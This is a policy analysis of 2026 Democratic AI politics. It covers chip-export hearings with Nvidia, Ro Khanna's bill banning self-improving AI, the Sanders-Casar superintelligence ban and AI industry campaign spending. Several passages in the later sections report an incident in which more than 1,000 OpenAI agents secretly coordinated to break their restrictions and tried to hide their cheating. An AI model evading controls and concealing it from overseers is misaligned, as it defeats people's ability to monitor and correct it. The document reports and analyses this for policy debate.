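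Senator Ruben Gallego wrote the subpoena that the Banking Committee authorized for use if Lutnick skips a hearing on December 17. Republican Thom Tillis proposed the motion. Democrats will no longer need Republican help to issue subpoenas when they take over the Senate's committees in January.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia gave $25 million toward President Trump's White House ballroom shortly before the administration allowed the company to sell its H200 chip to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Khanna says Vance 'has a lot to answer for' after Huang's testimony*). Jensen Huang told House members that the gift and the export decision were unconnected. The timing is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the gift led to the decision.

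Warren used the hearing to separate chip sales from the rest of AI policy. She said the country needed to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. But she added that, "no matter your view of AI regulation generally," she had never met an American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, also said the parties agreed on the subject.

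Chip export controls are separate from frontier AI regulation, which makes them an easy subject for a divided party. Democrats who disagree about licensing can all demand that the government enforce its existing export rules. A tough speech about Nvidia is therefore not evidence that the speaker wants rules for frontier AI.

Huang's testimony supports the view that some chips get past the chip controls, but it does not establish how many. Smuggling can raise the price of chips and make supplies less reliable, so even leaky controls can slow Chinese companies down. Scott also cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which customs checks can't stop because the chips never enter China.

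### The case for talking to China

On September 18, 2026, Meeks, Californians Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, and 26 other House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and the treasury. Bera had signed the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. He and his colleagues now wrote that a model could help someone create a deadly pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and that people in one country could misuse a model from another.

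According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), the signers wanted the administration to seek four things from a meeting with China the following week:

- shared safety standards and "red lines," meaning things neither country would allow
- a permanent channel for communicating in an AI emergency and reporting unusual events
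- joint work to keep advanced AI capabilities from spreading to others
- conversations between American and Chinese safety researchers

The signers came from several parts of the party and included Lieu; Brad Schneider, who chairs the New Democrat Coalition; and Greg Casar, the House sponsor of the superintelligence ban. Noah Smith had relied on the same argument four days earlier, when he called for scaring China about AI.

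The letter was a modest first step. An emergency channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, though it couldn't prevent the accident. Neither country would have to slow down or reveal its models to set one up. The requests in the summary did not include inspections or penalties, so a country that crossed a red line would face no agreed consequence.

The shared-danger argument also affects domestic policy, because American diplomats would have trouble asking China to accept tests and emergency shutdowns that Congress has not imposed on American companies. Lofgren and Eshoo's 2024 point that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries is persuasive only if the federal government does negotiate.

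### Khanna on the China committee

In January 2026 Hakeem Jeffries made Khanna the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China. Nvidia is headquartered in Khanna's district. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) quoted an unnamed source at an advocacy group who predicted that the appointment "could be a big win for Nvidia." Khanna's spokesperson, Sarah Drory, replied that he had been consulting academics and labor leaders about making AI benefit workers, and that tech leaders in his district had criticized him.

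By December, the prediction looked poor. Khanna helped lead one of the two committees that questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days earlier, he had said on television that the important question was "Did China steal our most advanced chips?" rather than Huang's personal conduct, according to The News International's *Ro Khanna demand answers from Jensen Huang* (2026). After the questioning, Khanna said Huang had testified that Vice President JD Vance telephoned Nvidia's board to urge it to reinstate him.

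Khanna took these positions when both parties were already criticizing Nvidia, so they are weaker evidence of his independence than a fight with a popular company would have been. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said Huang had been "very naive" about China, as quoted in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026).

As a member of the minority, Khanna could not call official hearings, so he organized "shadow" hearings. One in September urged Trump to raise human rights with President Xi Jinping during Xi's visit to Washington, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2026). Khanna has also called for the "safest, most excellent AI" and written to Chinese AI labs, though he has no authority over them.

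His shadow hearing on AI and cyberattacks took place on December 3, the same day Huang testified in the Senate. One witness was Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Another was Janet Egan of the Institute for Progress, one of the abundance organizations.

Khanna combined all three arguments about China in remarks quoted in IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). He called losing the AI race "an economic and national security nightmare," because Chinese surveillance could become the world's norm and the United States could be helpless against AI cyberattacks. But he also thought winning carelessly would be dangerous, since millions of people could lose their livelihoods and terrorists or other groups could develop biological weapons. He said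 that Congress must regulate AI and that "AI companies will not regulate themselves."

Khanna's most original point was that the country needed its lead over China so that it could regulate and tax AI, which reverses the competitiveness argument. "We can't do that if the best AI isn't American," he said. This is overstated for companies that sell AI services in the United States, since Congress can tax and regulate foreign businesses that operate there. But with free, downloadable models there may be no American company to license and no sale to tax, and those are the Chinese models that American businesses are adopting.

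Khanna had already proposed five principles for a treaty with China: a global pause on recursive self-improvement, a global pause on AI that exceeds human abilities, mandatory kill switches, mandatory audits, and strong verification that China was complying. He conceded that Trump would not negotiate a full treaty soon, so he also listed areas where the two countries could act quickly.

The first was protecting the internet. Khanna repeated a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, might use AI to bring down the internet in as little as six months. He said that freely downloadable Chinese models have far fewer safeguards against cyberattacks than most American ones, and that people were already using them to launch automated attacks. An economic crash after a failure of critical infrastructure "would hurt China just as much as it hurts us," he said.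 Cyberattacks are therefore a sensible place to start, because China has its own reasons to restrict the models.

The two pauses would be much harder to agree on. A country that stopped developing more capable AI while its rival secretly continued could lose its lead within months, so each government would want proof that the other had stopped. Inspectors might look for very large clusters of advanced chips, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But a model that improves itself might need less computing power over time, and researchers can split a project among smaller sites.

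Inspectors would also need a reasonably complete count of the chips in each country. The Nvidia affair suggests that the United States doesn't have one even for chips that its own companies designed and sold through friendly countries. Foster's proposal to verify the location of exported chips would make smuggling harder now and give inspectors under a future treaty some of the records they would need, but it would not count the chips that China makes for itself.

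## How did Ro Khanna come to propose a ban on self-improving AI?

In August 2024 Ro Khanna opposed SB 1047, a California bill that did not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. In September 2026 he proposed licensing frontier models and banning recursive self-improvement until a federal agency allowed it. He moved toward this position in steps, asking for federal safety rules by September 2025 and for a federal regulator by February 2026. He made both requests months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but proposed the ban only after the hack.

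### From basic rules to seven principles

At a conference on September 17, 2025, Khanna said the problem with AI was a total lack of regulation, rather than too much of it. "We need basic safety regulations," he said, according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025). He was optimistic about AI in medicine and education, and he compared it to electricity, which also needed safeguards. He complained that nobody had asked him about AI and jobs during the 2024 campaign.

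He offered a full program on February 20, 2026, when he and Bernie Sanders spoke to more than 1,600 students at Stanford. Khanna (2026) set out its seven principles in an essay for Fox News:

1. Keep humans in the loop. Drivers would stay in self-driving trucks, for example, as pilots stay in planes.
2. Make every large company bargain with its workers, so that people AI displaces get new roles and a share of the gains.
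3. End the tax code's bias toward machines, and pay every American a yearly dividend for the data they generate.
4. Create a Future Workforce Administration, a public jobs program paid for by taxes on great wealth and on AI that replaces labor.
5. Make data centers serve the communities that power them. Companies would pay their full electricity bills, use renewable energy and share computing power with schools and libraries.
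6. Stop AI from "weaponizing our public discourse," partly by ending platforms' legal protection for violent content they amplify.
7. Regulate AI through mandatory outside checks on advanced models and a strong federal agency.

The first four principles are about work and taxes. Only the seventh deals with dangerous models, but it was already stricter than anything Khanna had wanted in 2024. He said the agency should regulate AI as the government regulates nuclear energy and aviation, which implied licensing, though he did not use the word.

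He also told the students that he was an "AI democratist," not an "AI accelerationist" or an "AI doomer." By this he meant that he cared most about who controls the technology and who profits from it.

### Conditions for data centers, then a pause

At the same event, Sanders repeated his call for a national data center pause. Khanna disagreed. Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’* that Khanna wanted to "steer" AI and follow a "Singapore model," with renewable energy and efficient use of water. Singapore's model started with a pause, so the two positions were closer than they sounded. The country largely stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began admitting them again in 2022 under efficiency standards.

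Khanna kept to this position through the spring. In April he repeated the seven principles in *AI for the People* (Khanna 2026) and attacked President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. He wrote that voluntary cooperation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was not enough and that the country needed "clear, enforceable guardrails," but that the point was "not to slow innovation." Six days later, he told a reporter who asked about Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill to halt data centers that he did not support a moratorium (Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI* (2026)).

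In May, Khanna told Fortune, "We are going to need data centers," but in the same interview called existing ones "extractive, predatory tools." *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI* (Angelo, 2026) noted that he seemed torn, and that his complaint about personal data applied more to AI companies than to the data centers they rent. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* described his refusal to back a pause as his biggest break from Sanders.

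In August he partly gave way, telling Axios that he supported a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said companies had shoved data centers "down the throats of communities." Axios also asked whether he agreed with Sanders that AI companies should stop building machines humans can't control. Khanna, who announced his bill a month later, did not answer directly or endorse a halt to any kind of AI development. He said that he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and that developers should follow the principles in the pope's encyclical.

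### What the Human Control Over AI Act would do

By September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Khanna had posted a five-step plan on X. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the plan called for certification of new models, liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency. On September 28, CNBC reported that he would introduce a broader bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Only a summary of the bill is public, so its exact definitions and thresholds are unknown. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the main provisions.

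The ban would apply to models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. It would last until federal safeguards existed and the agency had approved the activity, with no announced end date. If a later Congress refused to fund the agency, nobody could give the approval and the ban would continue.

Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as self-improvement. The leading labs already use AI to write code and run experiments. Suppose a model finds a faster way to train its successor, and an engineer reads the proposal and approves it. If the ban covers this, the labs would be violating it on the day it took effect. If it covers only work that no person approves, a company could comply by having an employee approve everything without reading it. A workable definition has to fall somewhere between, perhaps based on whether the reviewer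 understood the change and could have refused it.

Enforcing any such definition requires measuring how much of the work AI is doing. A milder bipartisan bill, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI's part in building new AI. Khanna's agency would need the same measurements.

The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would set standards for kill switches, isolated test environments and "air gaps," which keep a computer physically separate from the internet. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. If the agency chose the auditors, this would improve on the Illinois law, under which companies choose and pay their own.

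AI companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, but no insurer could pay for the kind of disaster Khanna has in mind. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957 and limited what plant owners would owe after an accident. Without a similar limit, AI companies might be unable to buy the insurance at any price, which would make the requirement a second ban. But a limit would give them less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

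Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would people who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. The penalties could deter an engineer from turning off a monitor to save time, but they would do less to prevent incidents like the one at OpenAI in July, when the agents themselves got around the restrictions.

The bill would also have the agency regulate the advanced chips that labs use. It calls for the administration to seek enforceable agreements with China and use targeted export controls.

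Khanna's bill had little chance of passing in 2026. Congressional sources told Gold in September that only a narrower Senate bill, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing, might pass before 2027.

### How it compares with his objections to SB 1047

In 2024, Khanna complained that SB 1047 would be ineffective and would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses. His proposed agency would concentrate on four very large developers, which is consistent with that concern. But SB 1047 also spared small developers. A licensing law could easily do more indirect harm to small firms than SB 1047, because a startup that builds on OpenAI's models would have to wait whenever OpenAI was waiting for a license.

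Khanna had also wanted to begin with labels on AI-generated products, privacy rules and antitrust measures. The announced provisions of the Human Control Over AI Act include none of these, although he still supports action on privacy and corporate power.

The letter he signed with seven colleagues made broader objections, and his position on them now varies:

- **Thin evidence.** Khanna told CNBC in September 2026 that "there's actually a civilizational extinction risk," which reverses the letter's judgment.
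- **Open models.** The letter warned that SB 1047 would hurt freely downloadable models. A license requirement could hurt them more, because an agency might refuse to approve a model that its maker can't withdraw. Meta, the best-known American developer of such models in 2024, is not among the four companies on which the agency would concentrate.
- **Companies leaving California.** A federal law removes this problem, though a company could still move work abroad.
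- **Congress should act.** On this Khanna has been consistent, and he has now proposed what the federal law should contain.

Neither the Stanford principles nor the April manifesto mentions SB 1047, so readers can't tell from them whether Khanna thinks he was wrong about the California bill or right given what people knew at the time.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Human Control Over AI Act | Sanders and Casar bill |
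|---|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Recursive self-improvement, until an agency approves | Superintelligence, permanently |
| Other frontier models | No approval needed | License to train and to deploy | Pause until rules exist; then approval before public release |
| Outside checks | Yearly auditor hired by the company | Auditors inside each lab, reporting to the agency | Monitoring by a new department |
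| Penalties | Civil penalties tied to training cost, plus damages | Criminal penalties for some acts by employees | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | None | Agreements and targeted export controls | Agreements to ban superintelligence; export controls |

### The permanent ban from Sanders and Casar

Khanna announced his bill five days after Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled theirs. The two proposals share a good deal, including a new federal regulator, but Khanna's would ban a way of making AI, while the main ban in the Sanders-Casar bill is based on how capable the finished system is.

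Suppose human researchers, without using self-improving AI, built a system that outperformed people at nearly everything. Their company could apply for a license under Khanna's bill, but under the other bill no official could approve the system, and the new department would supervise its destruction.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," as well as systems that could easily be modified to reach that level. Read literally, this might cover some models already on sale, which match skilled people at many kinds of work. A second part of the definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

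The bills overlap on self-modification. Roll Call reports that Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach."

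Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. They could raise the same objection to Khanna's ban, which would not depend on an agreement with China. On the day Casar and Sanders unveiled their bill, Khanna called for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." His principles for a treaty go further than his domestic bill because they include a global pause on AI that exceeds human abilities.

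### What technology leaders and labor have said

Khanna's best-known quarrels with technology leaders have been about a wealth tax and foreign aid, not frontier safety. Bloomberg Government's *Silicon Valley’s Congressman Is Taking on AI, Hawking Wealth Tax* (2026) says Silicon Valley "turned against him" in late December 2025, and Axios attributes the anger to his support for a wealth tax. In June 2026, Elon Musk called him evil and threatened to sue him over his statements about Musk's cuts to foreign aid. In August, Pirate Wires (2026) reported that founders and investors were disputing his case for the tax, and alleged that he had used AI to write many of his posts about the tax and data centers. The allegation is embarrassing if true, but it doesn't affect whether his policies would work.

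The industry's more serious objection to strict rules is that China would gain. The economist Paul Krugman raised this with Khanna in a June 26 interview, *Catching Up With Ro Khanna* (Krugman 2026). Khanna answered that Chinese courts were already limiting layoffs caused by AI, and that American companies could win foreign customers by selling the safest products. This is a reasonable answer about taxes and consumer safety, but it doesn't address recursive self-improvement, where critics fear that China would gain a large technical lead as well as more customers.

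Labor has been friendlier to Khanna. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's federation of unions, told Axios that his Work for America plan was "way more developed and worker- and job-centered" than Governor Newsom's order on AI and jobs. The plan would hire a million people for public works and technical training. Khanna told Krugman it would cost about $50 billion a year, which he would raise by taxing companies' use of AI. That is about $50,000 a year per worker, a modest sum if it has to cover pay, benefits, training and administration.

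Unions could still have reason to complain. The Human Control Over AI Act has no announced protection for workers replaced by existing AI, and a data center pause in Michigan or Wisconsin would delay some of the construction that has been filling apprenticeship programs in the building trades.

### Why did he change?

Explaining his position, Khanna told Krugman that if AI is the most important technology since fire, as its makers claim, it should have a federal agency, as electricity and nuclear power do. He also said he based the September bill on conversations with safety nonprofits, not on what AI executives wanted. He named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research and METR, which tests what AI models can do.

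Those conversations probably shaped the bill. Embedded auditors and air gaps are specialists' ideas, and Khanna said he wanted the bill "to give voice to the AI safety community." But expert warnings alone can't explain why he changed his mind. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, although Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, whose fears he cited in his April manifesto, were two of the four professors who urged California's leaders to enact it.

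The hacking incidents explain more of the difference. When Krugman asked about runaway models in June, Khanna discussed the administration's inaction and the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, but not extinction. The next month, the public learned that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had secretly coordinated to break their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking the rules.

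Khanna's proposals on logging, containment and models escaping onto the internet all address that kind of failure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had their "kill switch" bill ready within days of the disclosure. In September, after Coxon resigned, another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams. But the incidents can't explain Khanna's support for a federal regulator, which he announced five months before the hack.

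Voters' fears about jobs explain much of Khanna's earlier agenda. He told Krugman that at Suffolk University's graduation in May, his calls to tax billionaires and AI and to create a jobs program got the most applause. He had nearly left AI out of the speech. Angelo cites a Gallup poll in which excitement about AI among young people fell from 36 to 22 percent in a year. But these fears explain the ban poorly, because today's models can replace workers without improving themselves. At most, a ban would slow the arrival of models that could replace more workers.

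Khanna's choice of states for a data center pause could suggest an electoral motive. He had not ruled out running for president in 2028 when he spoke to Fortune in May, and his list included Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which the winner carried in each of the last three presidential elections. It left out Virginia, which has many data centers. But residents had organized strongly against data centers in Michigan and Wisconsin, so he could have chosen those states out of concern for their communities. And if he had simply wanted to please progressive voters, he could have joined Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez when they introduced their national bill in March.

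Khanna's public statements don't show how much ambition mattered, because a candidate who sincerely feared AI and one who only wanted votes could both have taken the positions he took in September. The dates of his meetings with the safety groups would at least help clarify what role the hack played. If he was already discussing a ban with them before July, the hack gave him a better chance to propose it, but if the meetings began afterward, he probably sought advice because of the hack.

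## Does industry money explain their positions?

Donors with technology fortunes paid for much of the abundance movement's growth, and AI executives and investors spent heavily in Democratic primaries in 2026. Critics on the left think this money explains why some Democrats go easy on AI companies. But some of it came from people who want stricter AI rules, and many of the Democrats discussed here came to favor stricter rules during the industry's most expensive campaign yet.

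### The critics' claim

Regunberg (2025), a former Rhode Island state representative, made the general argument in *Why the “Abundance Agenda” Could Sink the Democratic Party*, published in The Nation two months after *Abundance* came out. He writes that critics like him don't object to zoning reform but fear that abundance gives Democrats a "permission structure" for ignoring public anger at corporations, because it offers them bureaucracy to be angry at instead. He quotes Thompson telling a podcast host that the book was "trying to win a certain intra-left coalitional fight."

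The Revolving Door Project applies the argument to AI. It says the movement's reforms would benefit AI companies and other large technology firms that want less scrutiny, and that abundance politics gives AI companies a route to light regulation through the Democratic Party.

Industry money could make these positions more influential without changing anyone's mind. A donor can pay for conferences, magazines and staff for people who already agree, giving them more influence than equally sincere writers without rich backers. Critics who make this version of the claim don't have to show that anyone changed their opinion for money.

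Much of Revolving Door Project's evidence consists of quotations. *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025), which the group published, collected podcast interviews in which Klein repeated his wish to reconcile liberals with technology. Klein plainly meant it, but a person can like technology and want rules for it. Most of the group's other quotations concern power lines and data centers. In one, however, Derek Kaufman of Inclusive Abundance joined Americans for Responsible Innovation in asking Congress for more money for the AI work of NIST, the federal standards agency. That suggests support for regulation, since a better-funded NIST would make AI companies easier to regulate.

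### The $120 million fund and its donors

In March 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced that it would spend at least $120 million over three years on abundance and economic growth. Its *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) says that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, committed $60 million and that other private funders matched it. The announcement thanks Patrick Collison of Stripe for a contribution but does not state the amount. The New Republic mistakenly reported that half the money came from Collison, possibly because Philanthropy News Digest's *Open Philanthropy launches $120 million fund to promote abundance* said that Collison "and other donors" matched the $60 million.

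The correction only slightly weakens the critics' general point, since Moskovitz's fortune also came from technology. The fund's purposes weaken it more, because the announcement lists housing, science funding, energy permits, clinical trials, non-compete agreements and occupational licensing but doesn't mention AI regulation. The grantmaker had already given almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015 and more than $20 million to innovation policy since 2021.

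The grantmaker also paid for work on AI's dangers. When Reid (2025) introduced the fund's director in *Announcing the new leader of our Abundance and Growth Fund*, the grantmaker's website listed "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" among its causes. It was therefore supporting both groups that want fewer obstacles to building and people who worry about what AI companies are developing.

Its grantees don't fit the claim neatly either. The grantmaker helped found the Institute for Progress, which wants faster permits for AI's power supply but also supplied a witness for Ro Khanna's hearing on AI and cyberattacks. It also helped start several of the YIMBY housing groups, whose allies in the California legislature included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. The New Republic reports that The Argument has money from Collison, Open Philanthropy and the investor John Arnold. Kelsey Piper, who writes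 for The Argument, called on the government to regulate the AI labs.

Arnold has a clearer conflict of interest. He made his money trading energy and later joined Meta's board to advise on power for its data centers. His philanthropy, Arnold Ventures, funds a network of abundance academics. Faster energy permits would help Meta, so readers have good reason to be skeptical of his grantees' work on permits, but this conflict does little to explain their views on testing frontier models.

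The New Republic also names two trade associations among the sponsors of the Abundance 2025 conference. One was the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Its sponsorship is the most direct link between the movement and opponents of frontier AI rules, because the group lobbied against California's SB 53 that year. But sponsorship alone doesn't show that the conference organizers adopted the group's position.

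### Next American Era

Cheri Bustos, a former Illinois congresswoman who once ran the House Democrats' campaign committee, launched Next American Era in February 2026. She told Axios that the group shared many of the abundance movement's principles. According to Axios' *Centrist Dems strike back with new group* (2026), its main goals were cutting red tape, streamlining regulation and supporting workforce training. It planned to run issue ads but not to endorse candidates.

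Bustos had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle, as Revolving Door Project's *The AI Lobbyist Starting An Abundance Nonprofit* (2026) pointed out. Congress.wiki, an index of filings, also lists Bustos among OpenAI's lobbyists, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Oracle America Inc. fka Oracle Corporation* lists Bustos among Oracle's. Bustos was still lobbying in the quarter when the group began. A Senate filing from Mercury Public Affairs (2026), where Bustos is a partner, names Bustos as a lobbyist for Aiteo, a Nigerian energy company, between January and March.

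The New Republic described OpenAI and Oracle as Bustos's biggest clients and noted that Oracle spent over $11 million on lobbying in 2025. That figure covers all of Oracle's lobbyists, so readers might overestimate how much went to Mercury. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, reported that Oracle paid Mercury $30,000 a quarter. At that rate, Mercury would receive $120,000 a year, or about 1 percent of Oracle's total.

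Nobody outside Next American Era knows who funds it. It is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can take part in politics without naming its donors. The Revolving Door Project conceded that it didn't know the funders, but wrote that it seemed "safe to assume" that AI-friendly billionaires might be among them. The assumption is plausible, but the critics need to establish it because their argument depends on it.

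### The movement's reply

Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, answered the accusation at the Abundance 2025 conference. "Abundance is emergent. Abundance is bottom-up," he said. In his account, the movement formed because think tanks, housing activists, officials and journalists working on similar problems found one another, not because donors assembled it.

The movement's history suggests that industry money doesn't fully explain its positions. YIMBY activists, critics of legal procedure and clean-energy advocates had separate causes before anyone called them abundance liberals. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that more than 120 local politicians formed their own network in September 2025. Local officials have obvious reasons to care about rents and permits, regardless of what OpenAI wants.

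The New Republic replied that bottom-up movements organize large numbers of ordinary members, whereas Trembath had described a gathering of professionals. It called this a "grass-tops" strategy and noted that the Niskanen Center had published a plan for an abundance faction in June 2024. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving claims a "catalytic role" in funding the YIMBY movement, which also weakens Trembath's account. Many groups did start separately, but some relied on the same rich donor.

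### AI money in Democratic races

Most of the AI industry's campaign money went through two networks of super PACs. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, mostly on advertising, but can't give money to candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network's Democratic arm is Think Big.

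Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its Democratic arm is the Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic has stipulated that its money can't pay for election work. However, a gift that covers a nonprofit's other costs can free up money for campaigns. Public First's main super PAC also depends on large donors. For April through June 2026, Public First (2026) reported $3.4 million in contributions from individuals, of which only $250 came from donors who gave too little to be itemized.

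By July, Leading the Future had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing them, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, which draws on federal election filings. Public First had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats. Most of this money went to one primary, in New York's 12th District.

The table combines Sataua's figures with those of Guardrails Alliance (2026), an advocacy group that tracked the filings through May.

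| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12, primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| New York 12, primary | Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| Illinois 2, primary | Leading the Future: $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| Illinois 8, primary | Leading the Future: $1.14 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
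| Florida 25, general election | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25, general election | Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer, a Republican | Singer lost |

Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was not a clear supporter of the group's policies. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores's defeat still looked like a warning to other legislators because he had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, so it is hard to say what any one of them accomplished.

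CNBC counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two races still to come. A group can get a record like that by choosing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modeled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

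The advertisements also make the results hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups in the Illinois Democratic primaries seldom mentioned their own industries and mostly promised that their candidates would fight President Trump. Someone who voted for Bean after seeing such an ad had not endorsed light regulation of AI.

After the Bores race, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. In those elections, Leading the Future spent the most supporting a South Carolina Republican, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

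### Did the companies want the same thing?

AI companies disagree about frontier rules, whereas the claim that "industry money" buys light regulation assumes they want the same thing. A Democrat who wanted AI money in 2026 could look for it on either side. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. In New York's 12th District, the network that wanted stronger rules spent almost twice as much as the one that didn't.

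The companies disagreed much less about data centers. Axios reported in *AI's populist moment* in February 2026 that no AI super PAC, including those backed by Anthropic, had sided with the candidates who wanted to pause construction. Anthropic needs computing power as much as OpenAI does. The critics therefore have a stronger case that AI money favors building data centers than that it favors weak safety laws.

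### Why a matching donation isn't proof

Suppose ten candidates already want one national AI rulebook, and a super PAC spends $500,000 on each. If all ten win and vote for the rulebook, the money and the votes match perfectly, even though the money changed nobody's opinion and, if the seats were safe, didn't change who held them.

Valerie Foushee of North Carolina shows how hard it is to tell whether money shapes a politician's positions or follows them. By April 2026 the Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent roughly $1.6 million backing Foushee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later Foushee and the other leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the Great American AI Act, which would have limited state laws. That sequence doesn't prove that the money bought the decision, because Foushee already held the commission post in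 December 2025 and the PAC may have been helping a member whose views it liked. Josh Gottheimer signed the same rejection. White's *Election results* counts half a million dollars in super PAC support for him, but that figure combines crypto and AI money, so it doesn't show which industry wanted him in Congress.

A district can also influence both donations and votes. A member from Silicon Valley hears from technology workers every week and raises money from some of them. Khanna went from opposing SB 1047 to proposing licenses while representing the same district, so local industry can't fully explain either position. But between the two, his support for a wealth tax angered technology investors. If they stopped giving to him before he became stricter on AI, he had less to lose by changing. His quarterly fundraising reports would help show whether that happened.

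Money may even affect people who never receive any. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Election filings would not show that a legislator had quietly dropped an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores. But in the months after the primary, several prominent Democrats pursued new AI rules. Lori Trahan introduced a bill with emergency powers over dangerous models, and Newsom and Hochul began considering kill switches. Their fear of the hacking incidents and of voters evidently outweighed any fear of the spending.

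The best evidence of industry influence comes from lobbying rather than elections. AI companies urged Hochul to follow California's law before she rewrote the RAISE Act to match it. But she may simply have wanted the two states to have consistent rules. Her office's correspondence and drafts could show whether officials had decided on California's language before the companies asked for it.

Useful evidence about the abundance organizations would include grant agreements, messages from donors about AI policy, and changes in a group's position after it gained or lost a funder. Researchers could also compare groups that do similar work with and without technology money. Next American Era would be a good test if it disclosed its donors. Advertisements for overriding state AI laws would be close to what the critics predicted if the people behind Leading the Future paid for them.
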